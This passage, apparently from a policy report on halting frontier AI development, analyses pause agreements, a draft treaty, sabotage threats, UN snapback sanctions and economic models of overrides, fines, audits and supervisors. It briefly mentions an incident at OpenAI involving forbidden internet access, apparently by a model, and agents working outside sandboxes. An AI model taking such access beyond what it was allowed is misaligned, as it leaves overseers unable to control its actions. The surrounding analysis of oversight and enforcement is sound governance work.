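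Locks on chips don't remove this problem. American chips that stopped when their licenses ran out would reassure Beijing only if Chinese inspectors could check the licenses and knew where all the chips were. A government could also order its own officials to hand over the keys.

### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long two countries would voluntarily keep a pause. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheated from the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of its progress would come from picking up what the leader has already learned, but there would be less left to pick up as the gap narrowed.

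Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances alone gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first of the two-player tables. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts, and the country that cheated gets only 1.0, as in a race.

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and *w* the months before it is too late to respond. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

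1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means mw ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. So *m* can be at most 0.056, or about one finding for every 18 months of cheating. Together, the two limits mean the pause is sustainable only while *w* is at least 6.89 months.

At the start, *w* is 12 months for both countries. But compute doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. This date changes a lot across Gan's main variations on a proposed 36-month pause.

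| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never sustainable |
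| The countries are equal, and 12 months' progress is a decisive lead | 12.4 |

The payoffs are illustrative, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, though it depends on compute continuing to grow. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the cause of the shrinking.

Each side's compute helps show which case is closest to the real one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one and argues that this makes slowing down feasible. But Parrack puts one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. Gan gives a formula for how long a leader can sustain a pause if the follower learns nothing from it. With a six-month lag and Gan's other assumptions, the leader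 could sustain a pause for about ten months at nine to one and about two months at 3.5 to one. Any learning from American models would shorten both periods.

Deterrence in this model is also weak. With the minimum monitoring the model requires, a cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want better odds than the model requires.

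A state might also doubt that its rival would restart development in response to a violation. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. But in the takeoff scenario behind the model, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join it, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months, safety research makes a race survivable enough for the threat to become credible, and the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4.

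A country could solve this by arranging for training to restart automatically after a breach. That would also avoid the months of delay in Gan's example, where governments are slow to respond. But it would come close to a doomsday machine, since one false report could start the race that both countries were trying to avoid. Gan's model leaves out this risk because it assumes that every finding is true.

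### Stopping well short of the danger

If a treaty allowed AI development right up to the point of danger, a state that cheated could pass that point before anyone noticed. The limit has to be low enough that a violator would still need longer to reach the danger than the other states would need to detect the violation and stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this logic, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

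The margin has to be wider for AI because models help to build their successors, which speeds up progress. Gan's scenario starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three. If the danger lies at the end, only about three months of warning remain at the halfway point.

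| Where the halt begins | Time a full-speed violator would need to reach the danger |
|---|---|
| At the start | 18 months |
| A tenth of the way | 12 months |
| A quarter of the way | 7 months |
| Halfway | 3 months |

If detection and response together take six months, a halt at the halfway point comes too late, even though the permitted models are still far from dangerous. Progress may also be faster than forecast. If it is three times as fast, a planned year of warning becomes four months, so a country that needs a full year of warning should plan for three years.

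This makes an agreement harder to reach. The countries would have to give up models that nobody considers dangerous in themselves, and perhaps some that their companies already sell. Judged by a single company's tests, such a limit would usually trigger falsely.

### What a draft treaty leaves to governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Setting it this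 low leaves some room for training to become more efficient.

The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise the limit would have to keep falling. Within 120 days, countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. A new technical body would run the system, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

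| Situation | What the draft provides | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plans a run above 10²⁴ operations | A ban | Nobody, unless the technical body considers an exception |
| Someone plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | No training without written approval | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
| A government finds an unauthorized run above the limit | It must halt the run and report it | Nobody for the halt, the technical body for a restart |
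| An approved run shows worrying abilities | A possible pause | The technical body |
| A country suspects a hidden site | An inspection, with access within 24 hours | The United States and China, by consensus |
| A country breaks the agreement | More monitoring, loss of chips, or a call for sanctions | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Credible evidence points to a banned project | Sabotage or military action, normally as a last resort | Any member country, alone |

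The rules are strictest for countries that declare what they are doing. Larkmoor could not start a medium-sized run while either inspector withheld approval, so delay would favor the halt, as it does with an expiring chip license. But nearly all the consequences of cheating require a decision, and China and the United States could each block an inspection of a suspected site on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance themselves, using their intelligence agencies.

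The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the training limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either government could restore the old limit by doing nothing. If the lower limit instead stayed until both governments agreed to raise it, it would be much harder to undo, but they would be trusting one official with a great deal of power.

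Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Even if it did, enforcing it against either of the two leading powers would ultimately depend on the other's willingness to act alone.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Some strategists think countries can rely on such threats without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, or risked losing control of it, rivals would disable its project. They could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack data centers or power plants with cyberweapons. Missiles would be among the last options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary.

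They consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and a treaty without verification could not be enforced. Sabotage does not require the target's consent, and they argue that data centers are easy enough to attack that the threat of sabotage already acts as a deterrent.

The trigger is much vaguer than a count of operations. A country can expect an attack if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and before starting a training run, Larkmoor can't check what officials in Beijing believe. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one that is open-ended and has no purely technical solution.

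A vague red line can deter, as Schelling's climbers show, because someone who can't see the edge may stay well back from it. But AI improves in many small steps, and each step that brings no attack makes the next look safer. Secret sabotage makes this worse, because engineers who blame a bug will fix it and try again without learning that their country had crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that training runs often fail on their own, since this hides an attack.

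Their remedy is for the powers to spell out the stages of escalation in advance and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. This would help, but it requires much of the communication and verification that a treaty would need. MIRI's draft would supply a clearer trigger, since it presumes that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Sabotage seems more useful for backing up a stated limit like this than for replacing one.

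Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual deterrence could slow both sides but doubt that the deterrence would last. If AI helps developers detect intruders and secure their systems, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. Countries could then threaten each other only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They suggest that countries agree not to fortify data centers, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, and point out that building underground would add years and enormous expense. Their answer is reasonable for physical defenses but weaker for software, because they also want companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, and those protections would presumably make sabotage harder too.

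### Promising not to use a lead

Rivals would have less reason to attack an American AI project if they believed the United States would not use the resulting AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines two ways to persuade them. Costly signals, such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break, give rivals information or change American incentives. "Foreclosure guarantees" go further by making an American attack very difficult or impossible.

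Costly signals have two weaknesses between rival states. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Second, intentions change. Larkmoor's executives might break their promise even if their aims stayed the same, but a country can also elect new leaders, and power may change the ones it has.

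A US promise not to use AI to crush a rival can be less believable and still prevent an attack if the rival doubts that the United States will get the necessary AI. A rival that would lose 1,000 if it were crushed and 100 by attacking first would attack if it put the chance of being crushed above 10 percent. If it is certain that the United States will get the AI, the promise has to bring the chance that Washington would use it below 10 percent. If the rival instead sees a 50 percent chance that such an AI is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, the promise only has to bring the chance of use below 40 percent. A moderately believable promise could be enough, especially if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

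### How UN sanctions on Iran came back

The best real precedent for an automatic penalty between states comes from the Iran deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so if Iran had broken the deal, Russia or China could have blocked an ordinary vote to restore them. Resolution 2231 of 2015 got round this by reversing the question:

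1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member that wanted UN sanctions on Iran restored could veto the resolution to keep them lifted. Permanent members friendly to Iran could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

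France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19 the resolution to continue relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*), so it failed without a veto. A last attempt by Russia and China to extend the relief also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

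Once the process had begun, the sanctions returned without another decision, but a government had to choose to begin it. A Council report from the United Nations (2025) notes that the three European countries had opened the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020. They took the next step more than five years later, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The deadline may have forced the decision as much as anything Iran did that summer.

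Governments also disagreed about who could start the process. The United States tried to start it in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 still gave it that right. Most of the Council rejected the argument, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

The design achieved its immediate purpose in 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned over the objections of two permanent Security Council members, Russia and China. But both maintain that all UN measures against Iran have ended, Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

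On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* gives the vote as 11 in favor and two against, with two abstentions. Restoring the sanctions had not required a majority, but keeping the monitors required a new resolution, which the two states could veto. The sanctions remain in force, but the independent panel no longer monitors them.

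They had not brought Iran into compliance either. Eight days before the veto, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had voted to refer Iran to the Council over nuclear non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

An AI agreement could borrow the reversed vote and apply it to inspections too, so that monitoring continued unless both powers voted to end it. The accused country could then no longer protect itself with a veto. But a single government's accusation could start the process, and a country that wanted to race could make a false accusation.

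Iran was also much weaker than the countries that restored the sanctions. No vote could make the United States or China switch off its data centers. A vote could release the other country from its own promise to halt, but this would protect that country only if it still had time to respond.

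## Which mixtures of rule and judgment work best?

The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a mixture of judgment and automation. Most workable AI halts will probably combine both too, so their designers have to choose which steps to automate and how hard those steps should be to override. Economists have studied overrides in detail, mostly for central banks and government budgets, where a rule that allows no exceptions can do serious damage.

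### A rule that someone can break for a price

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) addresses the time inconsistency that makes promises of low inflation hard to believe. A government can make its promise more credible by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker would do too little in a severe recession. Lohmann's solution is to let the government dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

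Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government never dismisses the banker in this model, because the banker concedes just enough to make dismissal not worthwhile. The government therefore gets some flexibility without facing the consequences of an override. This depends on those consequences being mild enough that an override is sometimes worthwhile, but severe enough that it isn't always.

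Suppose Larkmoor's board gives the power to halt training to a safety officer who is more cautious than the board. The board would lose 40 by overriding the officer and 5 for each month of a halt, so it accepts a six-month halt, for a total loss of 30. If a rival's progress raises the monthly loss to 10, a six-month halt would lose the board 60 and it would override the officer, so the officer settles for four months.

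This example also shows a limit of the comparison with central banks. A severe recession is a good reason to relax a rule on inflation, but a rival's progress is no evidence that Larkmoor's model is safe. The officer overrides the halt because it has become expensive for the company, even if the danger is as great as before. The arrangement would suit AI better if the power to override belonged to someone who cared about the harm as much as the cost, as a legislature might.

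### When a simple limit is enough

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who expects to be tempted to overspend, and also to learn something nobody else can check, such as how badly she needs money this year. They ask which choices she should rule out beforehand, and find that the best answer always includes a minimum level of saving. Above some level of spending, no need could justify what she would choose, so the freedom to spend that much would only let her give in to temptation.

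A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best rule only if larger needs don't become rare too quickly. If temptation leads her to give the future half its proper weight, a need that is 1 percent larger must be no more than about 3 percent less common. If she gives the future nine-tenths of that weight, the figure is 11 percent. When this condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some intermediate choices. Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum, and if temptation is strong enough compared with how much her needs vary, she should leave herself no choice.

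Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that is biased toward spending, where the limit is a spending cap. An AI company is in a similar position, because it knows its own projects better than any outsider and wants to use more compute than is good for everyone else.

Suppose regulators limit how many chips Larkmoor can use while they investigate an alarm. Its legitimate work, such as repeating tests and fixing faults, needs between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, with every number in that range equally likely. Only Larkmoor knows the real number, and given the choice it would use 25 percent more than it needs. The loss in the table is the square of the gap, in thousands of chips, between what Larkmoor uses and what it needs.

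| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor chooses freely | 14.6 |
| Larkmoor gets exactly 15,000 chips | 8.3 |
| Larkmoor chooses freely up to 20,000 | 8.6 |
| Larkmoor chooses freely up to about 16,700 | 5.3 |

The best limit is well below the most chips Larkmoor could really need. Larkmoor will sometimes get fewer chips than it should, but a looser limit would let it take too many in more ordinary cases.

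### How large should the fine be?

Many decisions about a halt are all or nothing, so a limit on quantity doesn't help. In those cases, the penalty for an override matters most. As before, a halt costs Larkmoor 30, and continuing when the danger is real costs society 200, of which Larkmoor bears 20. Suppose also that 40 percent of triggers are false, that Larkmoor can find out which ones, and that the only penalty for overriding is a fine of 20.

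Larkmoor overrides a false trigger, because the fine is less than it would lose by halting. If the danger is real, it halts, because by continuing it would lose 20 to the fine and another 20 to its share of the harm.

| Arrangement | Average loss to society per trigger |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor always continues | 0.6 × 200 = 120 |
| Larkmoor always halts | 30 |
| Larkmoor can override for a fine of 20, which the government spends usefully | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
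| Larkmoor can override for a penalty of 20 that benefits nobody | 18 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 |

Allowing overrides is better than always halting because Larkmoor acts on information that the regulator doesn't have. This is true even if the penalty is pure waste, such as an order to leave useful machines idle. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects the earlier paper on a related point, showing that the best arrangement can include wasteful penalties even when there are only two possible levels of need.

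If Larkmoor can't be sure whether a trigger is false, the fine has to be higher, about 27, to make it halt whenever halting is worthwhile for society.

Now suppose that rivals keep training, so a halt costs Larkmoor 60. The extra 30 is business that goes to the rivals, so a halt still costs society 30. When the danger is real, continuing costs Larkmoor 40, which is less than 60, so Larkmoor overrides every trigger and society's average loss goes back up to 120. To work as intended, the fine now has to be above 40, so that Larkmoor halts for real dangers, and below 60, so that it doesn't halt for false ones. Before, the fine had to be between 10 and 30, so no single fine works in both situations.

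A regulator who doesn't know how much a halt would cost Larkmoor should choose the higher fine. If a fine of 50 turns out to be too high, Larkmoor halts for every trigger and society loses 30 on average. If a fine of 20 turns out to be too low, society loses 120.

Making Larkmoor liable for more of the harm would leave more room for error in setting the fine. The acceptable range of fines is 20 wide in both situations because Larkmoor bears 20 of the harm, which is its only reason to treat a real danger differently from a false trigger. If it bore 50, a quarter of the harm, a fine of 20 would work whether a halt cost it 30 or 60. If it bore none, no fine could make it halt only for real dangers.

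The burden of a halt may also depend on what rivals expect. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) examines governments that fix their exchange rate but can change it if they accept a political penalty. This escape clause may work as intended or turn out far worse than fixing the rate permanently. If people expect a devaluation, defending the currency becomes more expensive, which makes a devaluation more likely.

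Larkmoor's fine of 20 has the same weakness. If rivals expect Larkmoor to halt for a real danger, they stop too, and halting costs it 30, so it halts. If they expect it to override, they keep training, and halting costs it 60, so it overrides. Either expectation would prove correct. With a fine of 50, Larkmoor would halt for a real danger whatever its rivals expected.

Other research on government budgets also favors heavy penalties. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, assume that penalties have an upper limit and hurt society as well as the government. If the probabilities of different shocks meet a certain condition, the best rule is a deficit limit backed by the largest possible penalty. The government should break the limit in extreme cases only if the available penalties are weak and such cases are rare. If extreme cases were common, loosening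 the limit would presumably be better. Similarly, if a trigger is false 40 percent of the time, improving the test matters more than choosing the fine carefully.

### Checking the excuse

A regulator could check whether the trigger was false instead of fining Larkmoor for an override. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if audits cost little enough, the best rule allows free choice up to a limit and audits anyone who wants to exceed it. These audits also keep people with smaller needs from getting more by exaggerating. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to check only medium-sized requests. But a rule-maker who can't stick to decisions that look wasteful after an audit should keep the first rule.

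Germany's limits on government borrowing have long included an exception. Until 2010 it covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. The newer version covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament has to approve each use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

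An audit has the advantage that Larkmoor can't buy its way past a real danger, however much a halt would cost the company. If the auditor is always right and Larkmoor pays 5 for each audit, it asks for one only when the trigger is false. The average loss is then 18 + 0.4 × 5 = 20, whether a halt costs Larkmoor 30 or 60.

But the auditor has to be very accurate. If audits are free for Larkmoor, it will ask for one every time, and each real danger that the auditor clears by mistake adds 170 to society's loss. Once the auditor clears more than about 12 percent of real dangers, society would be better off if Larkmoor halted every time. METR's inconclusive assessment of Anthropic suggests that an auditor of a frontier model might well clear more than that.

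### Stop first, then decide

The most promising mixture for AI is probably a short automatic stop, after which an outside reviewer decides whether work may resume. Nobody has to order the stop, a step that OpenAI's staff failed to take on June 27. The restart is the weak point, because the reviewer may give in to pressure and approve everything. The reviewer may also approve nothing, since people will blame a reviewer much more for a disastrous restart than for a halt that lasts too long.

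A halt that lapses unless someone renews it can't drag on because of a timid reviewer or an official with a grudge. But it gives the company a reason to obstruct the investigation until the halt lapses.

These two designs differ only when the review is inconclusive. Suppose the automatic stop lasts a week, at a cost of about 1.2, and in half of cases the review finds out by then whether the danger is real. If the danger turns out to be real, the halt always continues for the full six months.

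| Share of triggers that are real | Unresolved halts continue for six months | Unresolved halts lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Average loss of 24 | Average loss of 70 |
| 10 percent | Average loss of 17 | Average loss of 13 |

If an alarm is sensitive and often goes off for no reason, the halts it triggers should lapse by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal, which would suit these alarms. A halt based on stronger evidence should continue until the same body is satisfied that it can end and approves the restart.

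### Responding in steps

Officials may hesitate to use a power if their only option is drastic. A graded response gives them a smaller first step. At Larkmoor, that step might stop only the largest training run, while small experiments and services to customers continue.

Lohmann recommends that institutions have what German engineers call a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. The gold standard had no such part, and its breakdown was extremely costly for the countries involved. Germany's central banking system, by contrast, went through major changes in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy. In AI, an override could serve this purpose by cancelling one halt while leaving the rule in force for the next trigger. China's stock market regulator instead had to suspend its entire trading-halt rule within days.

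Officials may never get beyond the first steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's bank supervisor had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Deadlines would help. If Larkmoor hadn't fixed a problem within 30 days, the next step could follow unless the supervisor gave written reasons for waiting.

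### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting an independent team inside each frontier company, with the same access as employees. All the companies would pay into a fund that covers the team's salaries. The team could stop training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a sandbox. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive.

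This takes the decision away from people who would lose money by stopping. But the supervisor would still rely on the company for information and expertise, and might hope to work there later. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms and a cooling-off period before anyone moves from the team to the company, which would reduce the problem without solving it.

They would start with a contract because a law takes longer. They concede that a company facing a very costly stop could withdraw, much as Anthropic replaced its policy. A long notice period would make withdrawing harder, just as a delay makes a policy harder to amend.

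They also suggest that the power to stop work should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign would not have to stop alone. In Larkmoor's case, this could lower the cost of a halt from 60 toward 30. But if one important rival refused to sign, the power might never take effect.

### Deciding beforehand what must be finished

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." Someone still has to define the trigger, measure it and verify the result. The Comptroller General's role in the American budget cuts, for example, was supposedly mechanical but still involved discretion.

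Moving discretion elsewhere can still be useful if people exercise it before they know what they would lose from a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish, in advance, what review work it must complete before its next major step. This work could include particular tests, investigations of serious incidents, and a decision about each known uncertainty. They compare this approach to medical trials, in which researchers write down what will count as success before they see the results.

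Each company would also publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking took longer and longer compared with building, that would be a warning, but the trigger for a halt would be the unfinished work.

As with a required safety case, nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous. Larkmoor can't start training the next model while it is still puzzled by the last one, or quietly lower the standard after a bad result. The danger is a superficial review, in which a team completes every item on time without understanding the model, or the list is so narrow that it is easy to complete.

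The incident at OpenAI shows how much would still depend on judgment. A rule requiring the company to explain serious incidents before going further could have delayed the July tests, but only if someone had classified the forbidden internet access in May as serious.

The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. They acknowledge that companies will try to manipulate the published figures as soon as anything depends on them.

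### Overriding in public

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the supervisor publish every override, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. The supervisor would also have to record its own decisions not to act, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require of officials. Publication makes it hard to grant exceptions quietly, but how much it deters people depends on who is paying attention.

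Lohmann points out that voters can punish a government more severely than specialists can, but they won't follow a complicated excuse, while specialists can tell whether it is a good one. Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973. It regularly missed the target, explained why to the specialists who followed its work, and kept its reputation. Those specialists could see for themselves what was happening in the economy, but if Larkmoor's evidence were confidential, outsiders would have to trust the supervisor's account of it.

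Publishing names can also make people too cautious. If Larkmoor's safety officer expected public blame for a mistaken override but none for a needless halt, she would halt every time, and the average loss would be 30 instead of 18. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. The researchers would judge officials by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. This standard seems fair but may be hard to maintain after a disaster.

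### Practicing the halt

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want companies either to test it in front of independent observers or to admit that they haven't. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Regular drills could similarly make stopping seem normal at an AI company, and would reveal a missing password or an unclear chain of command before an emergency.

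If a halt costs Larkmoor 5 a month, a two-day drill every quarter would cost only about 1.3 a year. Drills carry some risk, because staff may mistake a real alarm for an exercise or an exercise for a real alarm. Officers made the second mistake in 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on their screens. A drill can show that Larkmoor's engineers can stop a training run, but two days is too short to show whether its board would accept a six-month halt.
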